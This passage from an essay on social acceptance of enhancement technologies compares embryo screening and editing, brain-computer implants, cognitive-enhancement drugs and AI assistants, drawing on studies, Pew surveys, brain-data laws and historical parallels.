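Visible benefit helped people accept ether and IVF, but embryo screening mostly lacks it. Parents can see that a daughter is healthy or clever, but not how a different embryo would have turned out. If screening halves a disease risk of 1 percent, one child in 200 avoids the disease because of it, and nobody can tell which one. Children whose parents chose them in 2026 for a low risk of Alzheimer's won't reach the usual age for it until the 2090s. The lack of visible benefit may not hurt sales, because parents of a bright child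 will be tempted to credit the test, as Byers credited Radithor. Use could therefore grow without evidence that screening works. Editing that prevented a severe childhood disease would show its benefit much sooner.

The third party who matters most here is the child. The child can't consent, but babies can't consent to vaccination either, so lack of consent cannot settle the question. Parents who vaccinate, however, have good evidence that the child will benefit. Selection and editing differ in whom they can harm. If parents had chosen another embryo, the child they have would not exist, so it is hard to say that the choice made that child worse off (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). An editing error damages an embryo that might have grown into a healthy person, so the resulting child has a straightforward complaint. A selected child can still suffer from the parents' expectations.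 The bioethicist James Tabery imagines parents saying "We paid for you to be smart" to a child who is struggling at school.

No government requires embryo screening or gene editing, so a mass movement like Leicester's against compulsory vaccination is unlikely. The disputes over contraception coverage suggest that conflict could intensify if governments or employers had to pay for screening, because opponents would be funding something they consider wrong.

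Companies control the scores and profit from them, while the child bears most of the risk. Juma expected strong opposition when a few people gain and others bear the risk. But the customers are hopeful parents, who attract more sympathy than investors do.

People who already accept IVF and embryo testing can accept polygenic screening without adopting a new moral concept, which should help it spread. But laws in most countries rely on the distinction between medical and non-medical traits, and legislators would have to replace it if they adopted Savulescu's proposal. Gene editing raises the newer question of whether parents may consent on behalf of descendants as well as their own child.

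Neither technology is reversible for the child. Selection leaves an ordinary genome, while an edit can be inherited. A person with an edit in one copy of a gene has a 50% chance of passing it to each child. If everyone has two children, the expected number of carriers stays at one each generation, so an error does not fade away. Unlike women on the pill, descendants who inherit an edit could not stop the intervention, which is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety before the first birth.

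The professionals who would have to vouch for these products have little trust in them. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that the scores are "not yet ready for prime time". Customers can't check a score themselves, just as an organ donor's family can't check a diagnosis of death. If many parents felt cheated, their distrust might spread to ordinary IVF.

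Cost limits screening to wealthy families, and Live Science notes that Medicaid, the public insurance program for poorer Americans, does not cover the IVF it requires. The problem is greatest for positional goods, such as college places. Suppose a college admits the top tenth of applicants by a test that tracks IQ. A gain of five points would raise an average child's chance of admission from 10 percent to about 17 percent, but only if few other parents bought the same gain. If nearly everyone did, the chance would return to about 10 percent, and a child without the gain would have a lower chance than before. In the survey reported by the Progress Educational Trust, a third of Americans said they would be likely to edit an embryo to improve a child's chances of university admission. Lower prices would let poorer families take part, but would also put more pressure on parents who would rather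 not.

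## Brain implants, drugs and AI assistants: which historical factors carry over

Adults can choose brain implants, stimulant drugs and AI assistants for themselves, whereas parents choose an embryo on behalf of a child. These routes to enhancement have spread very unevenly. Around 150 people have had an implant that links the brain to a computer, while more than a billion use AI assistants.

### How an implant turns attempted speech into text

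The best-documented user is a man with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sound of English he is attempting. A language model then looks for the likeliest sentence. In simplified form, the software chooses the sentence *W* with the highest score

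*S*(*W*) = *A*(*W*) + λ*L*(*W*)

where *A* measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals, *L* measures how plausible it is as English, and λ sets how much plausibility counts.

A high λ removes gibberish but can also turn a misread signal into a fluent sentence the user never meant. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the language model can outweigh the neural evidence. One line in the man's transcripts reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He rated it "mostly correct", a step below "one word wrong", so several of the words were probably not his.

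He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaged 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 percent of the words right. The system was less accurate in everyday use, getting 53 percent of his 183,060 sentences right the first time. Those sentences averaged about 11 words, so if word errors were independent, it got roughly 94 percent of the words right.

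That is still rapid progress. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists a 2021 experiment in which a participant limited to a 50-word vocabulary produced about 15 words per minute, a quarter of them wrong. The man with ALS can use a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

### Who has an implant

Mariska Vansteensel, a researcher in Utrecht, estimates that about 150 people have received neuronal implants, according to the Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. An earlier review had counted 67 trial volunteers by the end of 2023. More than 30 people have the implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman, in *Elon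 Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stressed that the implant remains experimental.

In March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, an implant that helps people with paralysis grasp objects, and surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial operation on July 13 (Liu, 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). NEO's electrodes sit on the membrane around the brain without penetrating it. Isaacs-Thomas (2026) reports that only adults up to age 60 with partial paralysis from a neck injury can get the implant.

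All these recipients are ill or injured. The best-known healthy recipient is Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of the technology, who had electrodes put into his own brain in Belize in 2014 and temporarily lost the ability to speak (Digital Trends, *Healthy neurologist pays for brain electrode implant in controversial self experiment*). In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a test of a memory implant, stimulating the brains of people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. Nobody knows whether a healthy person would gain as much.

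### Stimulant drugs in healthy adults

Stimulants are a much older route to enhancement, but their effects have been disappointing. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials that compared single doses with a placebo. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average person on the drug outscores 55 percent of people on the placebo, compared with 50 percent if the drug had no effect. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and recall by 0.43. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect.

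These tests measure simple abilities. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people a harder task, choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On each of the three drugs, they spent more time and made more moves than on the placebo, but chose less valuable sets.

People may not notice that a drug does little for them. In a 2013 experiment by Irena Ilieva and colleagues, healthy volunteers thought amphetamine had improved their performance more than the placebo had, although their test results barely differed. Like Byers with his radium tonic, they felt a benefit, and that feeling can sustain demand for such a drug.

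### AI assistants and their users' skills

The evidence that AI assistants help is much stronger, at least while people are using them. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40 percent less time, and independent graders rated their work 18 percent higher. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gain is probably larger now.

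Students who practice with an AI assistant can do worse once it is taken away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a study of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints and withheld answers did 127 percent better in practice than students without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

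Experienced professionals may lose skill too. In four Polish clinics that introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before its introduction. The study was not randomized, so something else could have caused the drop. But *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer service agents who had worked with an AI assistant stayed faster than before even when it broke down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

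Whether an assistant enhances its user in the strict sense therefore depends on its design and on how people use it. Erler and Müller don't think every loss of skill matters. Someone who doesn't want to master investing can reasonably leave it to an adviser, human or artificial. Erler and Müller are more troubled by a person who defers to a machine on serious moral choices and can only repeat the reasons it gives.

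### Why assistants escaped the debate about enhancement

Kass objected to drugs that improve a result without the person playing any part in the improvement. His objection applies more to a student who hands in a chatbot's essay than to one who takes Ritalin. Yet when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people argued about cheating, jobs, copyright and false answers, and seldom about human nature.

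One reason is that an assistant does nothing to the body. Companies offered it as software, so it needed no medical approval or prescription. People could try it privately for free and see at once what it did. It looked like a better search engine, and users rarely had to decide whether they wanted to be enhanced. The debate about enhancement had prepared people to object to pills and surgery, but the most widely used aid to thinking was software.

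This suggests that resistance depends partly on how people classify an innovation. A headset that reads brain signals from outside the skull could benefit in the same way if it worked well enough. Such devices are currently too slow and tiring for ordinary language, according to *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, though AI may be changing that.

### Opinion on implants and on AI

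In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 Americans about brain chips that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information". In the results, published in 2022, 56 percent thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13 percent thought it would be good. Seventy-eight percent would not want a chip themselves, but 77 percent favored using such chips to help paralyzed people move. The public thus judged the same hardware differently for therapy than for enhancement, a distinction philosophers find hard to defend.

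That survey came before Neuralink's first human implant in 2024, so it can't show how people react to seeing one work. In a 2016 Pew survey that worded the question differently, 66 percent did not want a brain chip, so refusal does not seem to have faded between the two surveys.

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened as more of them have used it. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025. In the 2025 survey, 53 percent expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16 percent expected it to improve it. AI has therefore come into wide use without moral approval or much enthusiasm. Familiarity may still reduce the concern.

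### The first rules on brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 so that the law must protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued the company over its handling of his data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to review the device. Chile created the right before most people owned a device that could be used to violate it, whereas vaccination and the pill were in use long before legislators settled how to protect the people who used them.

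In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against nonmedical use in children and warns employers against monitoring workers' brains for productivity.

In the United States, Colorado and California added brain data to existing privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. California's definition also includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while Connecticut's does not. All four laws govern what companies may do with the data, but none covers whether a healthy person may have an implant.

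### Testing the eight factors

The benefit of a brain implant is obvious when a paralyzed person can suddenly talk to their family, but a healthy person would undergo brain surgery for little visible gain. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people control a computer mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, and Neuralink's fastest users have slightly exceeded 10. Those users can type about 40 words per minute, well short of the 140 that the company counts as conversational speed. By contrast, the benefit of an AI assistant appears in seconds, while any loss of skill takes months to notice.

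Harm to third parties matters most for AI assistants. A translator can lose work to an assistant she has never used, just as Scammony's neighbor could catch smallpox from someone else's inoculation. An implant or a pill mainly endangers its user, although an implant that controls a robotic arm could injure a bystander if it malfunctioned or were hacked.

No government compels anyone to use these technologies, whereas Victorian laws made vaccination compulsory. Soldiers are a possible exception. Erler and Müller point out that soldiers must follow orders, and that the American and Chinese militaries are reportedly interested in implants for silent communication and faster decisions.

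Companies have a degree of control with few parallels in medicine, because they hold the software and often the data. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), a set of recommendations by implant trial participants, calls for a binding code of practice. The participants also want access to their own brain data at any time, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Like the women who demanded a leaflet with the pill, they are users asking for better terms, so their criticism is likely to improve the product.

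Brain implants may require new ideas about responsibility. Erler and Müller ask whether a person is fully to blame if a passing thought they could hardly control triggers a harmful command. In 1991 the US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants for children, partly because many of its members did not regard deafness as a defect. In 2000 it accepted the implants as one option among several. Makers of brain implants should therefore not assume that everyone they hope to help wants one.

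The routes differ sharply in how easily they can be reversed. A stimulant wears off in hours, whereas removing an implant requires another operation. Pew found that 59 percent of Americans would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. But removing an implant can also harm the patient. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, she tried to buy the device, but surgeons took it out.

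So far, little evidence supports trust in implants. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and rarely follow them for long enough. It concludes that no type of implant can yet be called generally safe. Hospitals and ethics boards lend the trials credibility, whereas AI assistants reached most of their users without such intermediaries.

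Cost and access heavily favor AI assistants, since anyone with a phone can use one for free. Implants require neurosurgeons, and Chinese developers haven't worked out who will pay for them. If an implant ever improved a healthy mind, its price would create the same unfairness that the price of embryo screening does.

### Implants that depend on a company

Unlike a transplanted kidney, which keeps working after the surgeon retires, a brain implant may stop working if the company that made it fails, as users of an artificial retina discovered. The California company Second Sight sold the Argus II, which sent images from a camera in a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes in the eye and gave blind people a crude form of sight. More than 350 people received one.

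Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, an investigation for IEEE Spectrum, Strickland and Harris (2022) describe users who could not reliably get repairs or spare parts. When the Dutch user Jeroen Perk broke his external processor, the company could not help, and he had to rely on doctors and other patients to get his vision back.

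The Argus II passed its trials and won approval in Europe and the United States. Regulators asked whether it was safe and whether it worked, but not who would maintain it in ten years. The trial participants' guidelines ask researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a study ends. A stronger remedy would be to require companies to keep money in reserve, or to publish their designs if they close.

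Dependence on the maker also has advantages. After most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of place in 2024, engineers rewrote the software and restored much of his control. But a company that can improve a device remotely can also degrade it or start charging for it. Users of AI assistants may resist such changes. When OpenAI abruptly replaced a popular model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Losing a chatbot is less serious than losing one's sight, but these users were resisting the removal of an innovation, which earlier disputes about acceptance rarely involved.

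### Pressure from employers and rivals

Workers who refuse enhancement may lose their jobs to competitors who accept it, a pressure that patients offered ether did not face. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive told employees that the company now expected everyone to use AI and would consider their use of it in performance reviews. An employer could also require headsets that monitor attention. Erler and Müller suggest that requiring them may not differ in principle from requiring training, but they note that the readings may be unreliable, that some people work well while distracted, and that a wandering mind can be creative.

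Workers can resist such pressure together. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. The bar on compulsory use resembles the conscience clause on vaccination, except that writers don't have to give a reason for refusing.

Governments feel competitive pressure too. China's government has made brain-computer interfaces a strategic industry and sped up trials, according to The Next Web's *China just approved the world’s first commercial brain implant* (2026). Such competition could bring a useful treatment to patients sooner, but it also gives officials a reason to see caution as falling behind other countries, whatever the evidence on safety.

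### The argument that people must keep up with AI

Musk has gone further, arguing that AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes this as a common idea in Silicon Valley and presents Arbaugh as its forerunner. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will continue to improve at mental work.
2. People who can't match it will lose their jobs and their influence.
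3. A direct link between brain and computer would let people keep pace.
4. Therefore people should develop such links and use them.

The third premise is the weakest. *The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much information their senses take in. If so, the brain is the limit rather than the keyboard, and the paper suggests that a telephone would serve Musk as well as an implant. Neuralink's best results so far are close to 10 bits per second.

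Suppose someone who works with AI spends 10 percent of the day typing or talking to it, and the rest deciding what to ask and checking the answers. An implant that made the communication instantaneous would raise their output by about 11 percent, because the same work would take 90 percent of the time. A device that improved judgment or memory could do more, but none exists, and AI would keep improving after the surgery.

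The argument that people need brain implants to keep up with AI resembles the case for inoculation during an epidemic, because refusing is dangerous only if the threat arrives. But smallpox spread whatever people decided, whereas companies and governments choose how fast to build AI and where to deploy it. Elon Musk, for example, founded both Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and an AI company. An individual worker can't slow AI down and might sensibly accept an enhancement to stay employed. A society can also regulate AI or share the profits from it, so it should not treat implants as the only option.

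### Organized opposition and the speed of change

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that forecasts of AI's future wrongly treat the public as onlookers. He compares current protests to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12. Activists have gone on hunger strike, unions have bargained over AI, and some opponents try to spoil the data that companies use to train their models. He admits that the protests are too small to stop AI, but expects them to grow if people who lose work get nothing in return.

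Mokyr's account of resistance fits opposition to AI well, since the protesters are often people whose skills are losing value. Many are professionals, who may organize more easily than weavers could. Jedlička adds that whether the public blames AI for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. Hardly any of these opponents object to enhancement itself, so arguments about dignity or human nature would not provoke or calm them.

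These disputes also move quickly, whereas contraception took about a century to become fully legal in the United States. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. In an example of the kind of resistance Bauer valued, Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline at the end of March 2023 and let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more control over their data.

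Harms that take years to appear are harder to catch when a technology spreads quickly. A billion people had adopted AI assistants before anyone could follow a group of children who had grown up with them. Brain implants spread more slowly because each one requires surgery, and the first volunteers received theirs in the 1990s. But a company can change an implant's software overnight.

### Whether distrust of AI companies reaches medicine

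Distrust can spread from one technology to another, as it did from heart to kidney transplants in Britain. It could also spread from AI to brain implants, because some of the same people are behind both. Musk has companies in both fields, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to found. A scandal over a chatbot's use of private conversations could make patients wonder what the same people would do with brain data.

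So far Americans seem to distinguish between uses of AI. In the 2025 Pew survey that found so much concern about AI, 66 percent still thought it should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. They are warier about its use in their own care. In December 2022, 60 percent told Pew they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment.

Seeing a paralyzed person speak again with an implant could make implants look harmless for everyone. Companies have an interest in encouraging that inference, although healthy people have much less to gain from the operation. If implants harmed healthy customers, the treatment that patients need could lose volunteers, funding and public support.
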